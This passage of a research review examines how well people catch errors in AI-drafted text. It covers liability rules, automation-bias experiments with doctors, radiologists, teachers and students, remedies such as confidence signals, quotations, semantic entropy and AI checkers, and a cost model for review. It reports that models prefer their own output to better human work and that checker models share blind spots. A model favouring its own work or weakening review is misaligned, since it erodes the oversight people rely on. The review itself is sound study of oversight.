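A company could meet a requirement that a person be involved by having an employee read the output for plausibility and click "approve". AP's standard comes closest to the four-step review, because a journalist has to find support for a claim before publishing it. Florida's rule doesn't prescribe a method, so a signer could check nothing, but would be liable for any fake case that turned up.

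### Do these rules only shift the blame?

Critics object that such rules shift responsibility for errors from the developer to the user without reducing the errors. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the restriction on legal advice as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the Act relies on oversight although there is no evidence that oversight works.

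The critics are right that signing a draft does not change it. Only a developer can train a model to abstain more often, and Google's latest models show how much difference this can make. If users always bear the consequences of errors, developers have less reason to do this training. Court cases also give the critics some support. Years of penalties have not kept invented citations out of filings, and Charlotin credits the recent slowdown in new cases largely to better models and tools.

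Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules are meant to make the finished work safer, whatever the quality of the draft. A lawyer who could lose a case over a fake citation has a reason to look it up, and looking it up will usually expose it. The lawyer also knows what the text is for, while a developer can't tell whether an answer will end up in a court filing. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. More than one party can be responsible. Florida's rule binds the signer without excusing the developer, and Article 14 puts its main duties on the provider.

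This reply is convincing for Florida's rule, because the signer chose to file the document and can look up a case in minutes. It is much less convincing for a clerk who must approve hundreds of automated decisions a day without access to the underlying records. The clerk can't realistically find the errors, so making the clerk responsible only determines who is blamed for them.

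## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In the experiments closest to draft review, people caught from about a quarter to just over half of the errors. Primary-care doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes. Students told to mark problems in an AI-written report caught 54%. The rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant, so no single figure applies to all reviewers.

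### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when a lawyer cites a case that the model invented. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine did not mention it, such as an exception missing from a summary of a legal rule. According to the research review in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, automated aids can increase both kinds of error when people treat the output as more authoritative than other evidence and check less for themselves.

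Reviewers who check only the claims in a draft will miss omissions, which are common in some kinds of work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note.

Reviewers may miss an error because of automation bias, because they lack the knowledge to spot it, or because they read carelessly no matter who wrote the text. To separate these causes, an experiment has to compare reviewers with people who had no help from a machine, or with people who were told that a human wrote the same material. Few of the experiments do this, so most measure how many errors reviewers miss but not how many they miss because of automation bias.

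### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom appears. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They started missing more of these within about half an hour. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures for a target missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

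People can also miss errors when they monitor a reliable machine. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two flight-simulation tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected the failures well when watching the gauges was their only task, so a reviewer who is also doing other work may miss more errors than one who is only reviewing.

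Reviewers skip checks partly because they rarely see the consequences. If one draft in a hundred contains an error, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99 times and may never hear about the error. People who have seen errors seem to check more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how much they verified AI output. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. These are the students' own reports, though, and students who check more will also find more invented citations.

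If reviewers become less alert when a model improves, that can cancel some of the benefit, but usually not all of it. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 60% of them, which leaves eight. If a new model makes an error in only five drafts and the less alert reviewer catches 30% of them, three or four remain. The finished work is still better, although the reviewer contributes much less to it.

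### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

The study closest to everyday draft review is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty practising primary-care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

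Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error in it. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and five noticed the diabetic emergency. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A record that someone edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that they checked its facts.

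In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors in a real clinic might do worse, since a good model should make serious errors less often than in the simulation, where 22% of the drafts were faulty. But they may know the patient, and they can open the full record. It is also unclear how many of the 20 doctors would have missed the blood clot or the diabetic emergency if they had written the replies themselves.

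### Other measurements of catch rates

Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. Four were citations that were invented or misrepresented a real source, four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions that the data did not support. The students had to mark and explain each problem, and a mark counted only if the explanation identified the planted error. On average, they caught 54% of the errors. Those who had spent four weeks evaluating whole AI drafts caught 61%.

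The 54% is partly due to the study's design. Fan and Chang piloted the errors, aiming for a catch rate between 20% and 80% for each type, and planned to rewrite any that nearly everyone or nearly no one caught. The students also knew they were looking for problems, while someone reading a draft at work may expect none.

Students who were satisfied with their own work caught no more errors than those who were dissatisfied (the correlation was 0.015). This suggests that a reviewer's satisfaction does not indicate how thorough the review was. It does not show that the students would have misjudged how many errors they had found, because nobody asked them to estimate this.

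The table combines these results with two others that Fox and colleagues collected from earlier research.

| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary-care doctors | Serious errors in AI-drafted messages | About 25–33 |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | 50 |
| 639 undergraduates | Planted errors in an AI-written report | 54 |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 62 (range 42–92) |

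The clinicians' 50% detection rate is the most useful figure for omissions because they had the source beside them, as good draft review requires. Fox and colleagues consider even this an optimistic upper bound. The radiologists had an easier task, since a sentence with a missing word often reads oddly.

In another test that Fox and colleagues describe, two doctors judged whether clinical notes contained an error. One judged 81% of the notes correctly and the other 69%. These figures include correct notes that the doctors rightly passed, so they don't measure the share of errors the doctors caught.

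Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have flagged many things that did not matter. In another study, ten clinicians judged whether such flags were genuine, and they agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance.

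Reviewers who caught about half of the errors would still leave some in most long documents. At Claude Fable 5.2's error rate on AA-Omniscience, a memo with 20 obscure facts would contain 2.6 errors on average. A reviewer who caught 54% of them would leave 1.2. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in the memo would fall from 94% to about 71%.

### Doctors with wrong diagnostic advice

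Other experiments measure whether people follow wrong advice, which is slightly different from whether they correct a draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references.

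Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. The others received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group was which then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Correct advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning (%) | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 |
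| First-choice diagnosis correct (%) | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with correct advice, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the three with wrong advice, a fall of nearly 29 points.

Wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than correct advice did, but the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could be due to correct advice helping those who received it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

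### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The largest effects come from X-ray reading. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were simulated and did not come from a language model. They were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

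| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

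The experiment may exaggerate how far the suggestions misled people. Each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different images, and some images are harder to rate than others. There was also no round without suggestions. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids both problems by having nine readers examine the same brain scans with and without AI. Among cases where the software wrongly flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

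Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the experts is not strong evidence that experience gives full protection. Software that marks a spot on a scan also differs from a chatbot that writes a page of argument. Still, both studies show that trained people can change a correct judgment because a machine gives a different answer.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

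People also defer to other people, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to any suggested answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had.

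When four of the five answers were correct, the fair grade was 8. A teacher who left the original grade unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers' final grades were 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had given the original grade and 1.6 points off when they thought an algorithm had. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, which made the error 22% larger with the algorithm.

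Most of the remaining error therefore also occurred with a human label, even though the teachers could work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.4 points came from the suggested grade and how much from teachers' own habits.

When only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. Teachers tolerated an algorithm that was too strict but not one that was too generous. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who considered the algorithm competent and responsible were more likely to leave the harsh grade unchanged. This difference may not apply to factual writing, but it is a reason to expect reviewers to accept some kinds of machine error more readily than others.

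### Programmers and lawyers

Help from AI can also affect what reviewers notice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert programmers checked code using reviews written by a language model. The reviews shifted the programmers' attention and led them to find more minor problems, but did not help them find additional serious ones, save time or feel more confident. The study shows that a list of possible faults can direct attention to the wrong places, but it does not measure the share of errors that reviewers catch in AI-written code.

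For lawyers, the main evidence comes from finished filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, a number that had grown every year despite court penalties. The count includes AI-drafted filings by people representing themselves, as well as those by lawyers. It leaves out an unknown number of invented citations that filers removed before filing. The evidence from published papers is also limited, because most invented references seem to survive peer review but few reviewers look for them. An experiment that gave lawyers or journalists drafts with planted errors would be much more informative.

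### Evidence that people do not simply copy

Reviewers can fail by rejecting correct output as well as by accepting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors must have ignored, misunderstood or failed to obtain much of the good advice it could have given them.

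A large trial in real clinics also found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their medical history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report just before seeing the patient. If specialists were copying from these reports, their notes should have differed from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of note apart did no better than chance.

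Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught errors, because the researchers planted none and the chatbot's reports rarely conflicted with the doctors' notes. Reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases, and across history, diagnosis and tests they disagreed in about 3% to 6%. In most of the other cases, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. If a chatbot and a doctor usually reach the same conclusion, a doctor who copies the chatbot will write much the same note as one who does not.

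*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Physician's Weekly reports that in one pilot, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading or writing replies did not change.

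Clinicians in these pilots rarely sent a draft unedited, whereas more than a third of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did so with each faulty draft. Clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and their mistakes could harm real patients. But the pilots did not measure how many factual errors clinicians removed. Drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so clinicians may have made many of their edits to shorten them. The simulation also shows that a doctor can rewrite part of a message and miss the dangerous part.

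### What makes the difference

Subject expertise has the most consistent evidence of helping reviewers catch errors. In both imaging studies, very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and Liu and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect output. Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for expertise. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training in AI, and in Goulas and colleagues' experiment, the teachers who deferred most to the algorithm were younger, highly educated and confident with technology.

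The effect of time is less clear. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. The Chinese specialists spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report and showed no sign of copying. Time limits what a reviewer can do, since nobody can open 20 sources in five minutes, but these two studies suggest that more time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at other evidence.

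People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to Liu and colleagues. This is a problem for long factual drafts, because the claims that take the most work to check, such as an obscure precedent or a statement that no study exists, are also ones a model is likely to get wrong. Reviewers can miss errors even when a claim is easy to check, as the Greek teachers' grades show.

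Finally, it may help if reviewers form their own view before relying on the output. The specialists in the Chinese trial read the report first, but then questioned and examined the patient themselves. The doctors reviewing messages had a finished reply and no patient to examine. This could explain much of the difference between the two results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

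Reviewers who make a judgment before seeing an AI's output can still be swayed by it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. An AI's agreement can therefore make reviewers more confident in a judgment without giving them any new reason to believe it.

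## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Reviewers do better when they can see independent evidence for a claim, or when software flags which claims to check first. General warnings help less, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Even the remedies that work mostly raise accuracy by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

### Warnings and confidence signals

Warnings about particular answers helped doctors in a randomized trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each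 case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals helped only on the three faulty cases, the gain on those was about 15 points.

The traffic light gave the doctors new information about each case, not just a reminder to be careful, because Qazi and colleagues based it on the average rating from three models of different families. They tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed.

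A model can also express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people accept an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such phrases make people more accurate. The study gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, most with answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. The hedges appeared on randomly chosen answers, right or wrong. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly. The figures are statistical estimates, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two.

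| What people saw | When the AI was right (%) | When the AI was wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78 | 65 | 74 |
| AI answers without hedges | 89 | 33 | 64 |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 89 | 40 | 68 |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90 | 48 | 73 |

The first-person hedge raised overall accuracy by about nine points, while the impersonal one had no statistically significant effect. Because the hedges were random, they must have worked by making people more cautious, not by pointing to the wrong answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI still did best, and nearly all of them searched the web.

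Other experiments have found less benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes one in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. In another, confidence scores did not improve decisions because people and the AI did poorly on the same cases.

Showing uncertainty in detail can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Each group saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlights on uncertain words. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people opened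 a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

The scores in that experiment came from the model itself, and models often overestimate their own accuracy. The signals in the doctors' trial came from other models, which may be one reason they worked better.

### Explanations

An explanation gives a reviewer reasoning to check, but it also makes the answer more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both effects by giving 308 people hard factual questions and a model's answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

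Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions therefore helped people catch errors, but most people missed or ignored them.

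Some output formats may help reviewers catch more errors than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column shows how often their diagnosis matched the model's when the model was wrong, with a range where the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

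| Output | Model's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31 |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65 (first choice) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after adjusting statistically for whether the model was right, but it was not significant in the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. However, that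 comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

The clearest result is for the ranked list, and it is bad. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

### Evidence without the model's verdict

Reviewers can use a model's research without seeing its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times per sentence and defined its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

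The researchers then showed different parts of this output to separate groups of online raters and compared their accuracy on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Raters without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only search results and quotations. Of the nine kinds of help, only showing search results and quotations alone made a significant difference.

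Showing raters quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the checker was right but fell below that of unaided raters where it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

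Quotations stopped helping raters as they gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 82.7% without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, seeing the checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Evidence without a verdict may therefore help an occasional reviewer more than a professional fact-checker.

Links to sources also helped in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding three links cut agreement with it from 78% to 68%. With both an explanation and links, agreement was 77%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Some of that difference may exist because more careful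 people open more links.

Reviewers could also decide before they see the model's verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped little once doctors had formed their own hypotheses. Deciding first may protect reviewers from the model's errors while making them less likely to correct their own.

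### Sampling several answers

A reviewer with limited time needs to know where errors are likely. One clue is whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. If it hasn't reliably learned a fact, it may produce a different made-up answer on each attempt, a kind of error that researchers call confabulation.

Semantic entropy, a detection method published in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Software asks the model the same question several times, then uses a language model to test whether the answers imply one another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. "He died in 1902" and "1902 was the year of his death" therefore count as one answer, while "He died in 1903" starts a new group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

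H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If nine agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.47, and if they split into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.85. A reviewer should check the claim with the highest entropy first.

The grouping step can introduce mistakes. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) point out that the groups can depend on the order in which software compares the answers. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups and has a setting for how much weight rare meanings get. They report more stable uncertainty estimates than with earlier methods, particularly from small samples, though they worked only with short answers.

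No version can detect an error that the model repeats every time. This is a serious limitation because post-trained models often repeat the same false name when they are nearly certain of it.

Jain and colleagues used disagreement between an AI checker's runs to decide which sentences people should review. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences, about one in seven, to human raters. The checker alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Combining it with a majority vote of raters who saw quotations raised this to 91.3%. After the raters had gained practice, combining the checker with unaided raters still beat either alone. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

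Most of the remaining mistakes were on sentences that no person saw. The published percentages imply that the combined system gave about 168 wrong verdicts, and that the checker had given about 125 of them with high confidence.

### Checking references

Agreement between models can help identify invented references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models without web search and looked them up in three databases. Only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. When Naser asked the same model three times, 28.6% of the titles that appeared in only one answer matched a real work, and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two did.

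The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% overstates how much the filter improves a typical reference list, because the 16.5% figure covers only titles that no other model gave. Of all the citations, 58% matched a real work, or 83% under a looser rule that allowed more mistakes in the details.

The 95.6% may also be too high for references that models recall unaided. Some prompts gave models a list of papers to choose from, and models choosing from the same list would naturally agree on real titles. The overall share of citations that failed to match appears to include these prompts, because at 42% it is lower than the share for either classic papers (55%) or recent ones (74%) when models received no list. It is unclear whether the agreement figures also include them.

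The filter also discards every real work that fewer than three models name. Out of 100 titles given by exactly two models, it would remove about 87 real works along with 13 titles that had no match. The losses probably include many specialized works, because models cite famous ones more often. Depending on the model, the median real reference had about 360 to 1,130 citations, while 50 to 100 is typical in these fields. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to look up a reference, but not to delete it.

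Agreement between two versions of the same model is also weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated models. The lists from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models.

Looking up the reference is more direct than asking more models. Naser tested the database search by having GPT-4.1-mini check samples of its results on the web. All 75 of the sampled confident matches were real, but so were 8 of the 75 sampled references that the search had classed as invented. A reviewer should therefore try a second search before deleting a reference.

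Finding a cited work in a database shows that the work exists, but not that it supports the claim. The database record gives the title, authors, journal and year, while the evidence is in the work itself. On HalluHard's research questions, models with web search mostly went wrong by citing real works that did not support their claims, so checking only that the references existed would have missed most of these failures.

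### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check every claim in a draft, and may be more accurate than an untrained person. Jain and colleagues' checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%.

Adding a person to a strong model doesn't always improve the result. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds faults in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

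A second model is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the reviewing model normally misses a fifth of them, which would leave two. If five of the errors come from misconceptions that both models have learned, the reviewing model will miss those five and about one of the others, leaving six. The shared failures in *Humanity's First Exam* showed that this can happen even with models from different companies. Web search gives the second model evidence that does not depend on its training, although both models may still find the same bad page.

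Models can also be poor judges of their own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The finding is about whole pieces of work, so it does not show how many false statements a model would miss in its own draft. It is still a good reason not to let the model that wrote a draft decide whether a person's correction is an improvement.

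### The remedies ranked by strength of evidence

None of these studies measured how many errors professionals catch in a full draft, so the ranking below depends partly on how closely each experiment resembles that task.

| Rank | Remedy | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up references | Very reliable for confirming that a work exists, but no help with whether it supports the claim |
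| 2 | Sending uncertain claims to people | Improved fact-checking of real model output, even with practised raters |
| 3 | Showing evidence without a verdict | Helped in the same fact-checking task, and links helped in another experiment, but the benefit of quotations faded with practice |
| 4 | Warnings based on other models' ratings | Helped in a randomized trial with doctors, but the trial was small and tested two signals at once |
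| 5 | Agreement between models on references | Large differences in a large audit, but the filter discards real works and the design may inflate its accuracy |
| 6 | Hedged wording and the model's own confidence scores | One clear gain, but several experiments with none |
| 7 | Explanations | Mixed results, with more agreement with wrong answers in one experiment |

The table has no separate entry for a second model because its value depends on how people use its output. One checker helped raters when it gave them quotations but misled them when it also gave its reasoning and verdict.

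## When is human review worth its cost?

Human review is worth the reviewer's time when errors are common enough or harmful enough. As models improve, each hour of review removes fewer errors, so review stops being worthwhile on tasks where mistakes do little harm. It can still be worthwhile where a mistake could injure someone, even if it removes only a few errors from a thousand drafts.

### A simple cost model

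Reviewing a draft is worthwhile when:

p × c × H > k + (1 − p) × s × S

The left side is the average harm that review prevents, which is the chance that the draft contains an error (p) times the catch rate (c) times the harm the error would do (H). On the right, k is the cost of reviewing one draft, s is the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct draft, and S is the harm from doing so.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 5% of them contain an error, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Review then removes 30 errors and leaves 20. A better model cuts the error rate to 1%, but the catch rate falls to 40% because people are less alert when errors are rare. Review now removes four errors and leaves six. If each review costs $10, the total is $10,000 in both cases, but the cost of removing one error rises from about $333 to $2,500. The table shows the net benefit of review for different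 amounts of harm per error, ignoring spoiled drafts for now.

| Harm per error | Net benefit, 5% errors and 60% caught | Net benefit, 1% errors and 40% caught |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$7,000 | −$9,600 |
| $1,000 | $20,000 | −$6,000 |
| $10,000 | $290,000 | $30,000 |

At $1,000 per error, review is worth its cost with the older model but not with the newer one. Without review, the newer model's drafts contain ten errors, half as many as the older model's drafts contain after review.

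The errors that reviewers introduce matter more as models improve. If the reviewer introduces an error into 0.5% of the correct drafts, that adds about five errors with either model. Review is still worthwhile for accuracy with the older model, where it removes 30 errors, but with the newer model it removes only four and would make the work slightly worse even if the reviewer worked for free.

H should be the harm from the errors that the reviewer catches, which may differ from the average harm across all errors. A reviewer who corrects every misspelled name but misses every wrong dose can have a high catch rate and still prevent little harm.

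Reviewing AI-drafted medical messages can be worth a doctor's time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors caught a quarter to a third of these, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, they would remove one dangerous error in about every 50 drafts. At two minutes a draft, removing one would take less than two hours. If a newer model made a tenth as many dangerous errors, it would take about 17 hours, which a hospital might still consider worthwhile. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different kinds of error.

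### Does drafting and checking save time?

The cost model applies once a draft exists. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all also needs to know whether reading, checking and correcting a draft takes less time than writing without one. The best measurements come from medicine and show little or no time saved.

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of message drafts and found no strong evidence that the drafts saved time. In pilots that timed clinicians, replying took about as long as before, and in one, reading took longer. In another pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

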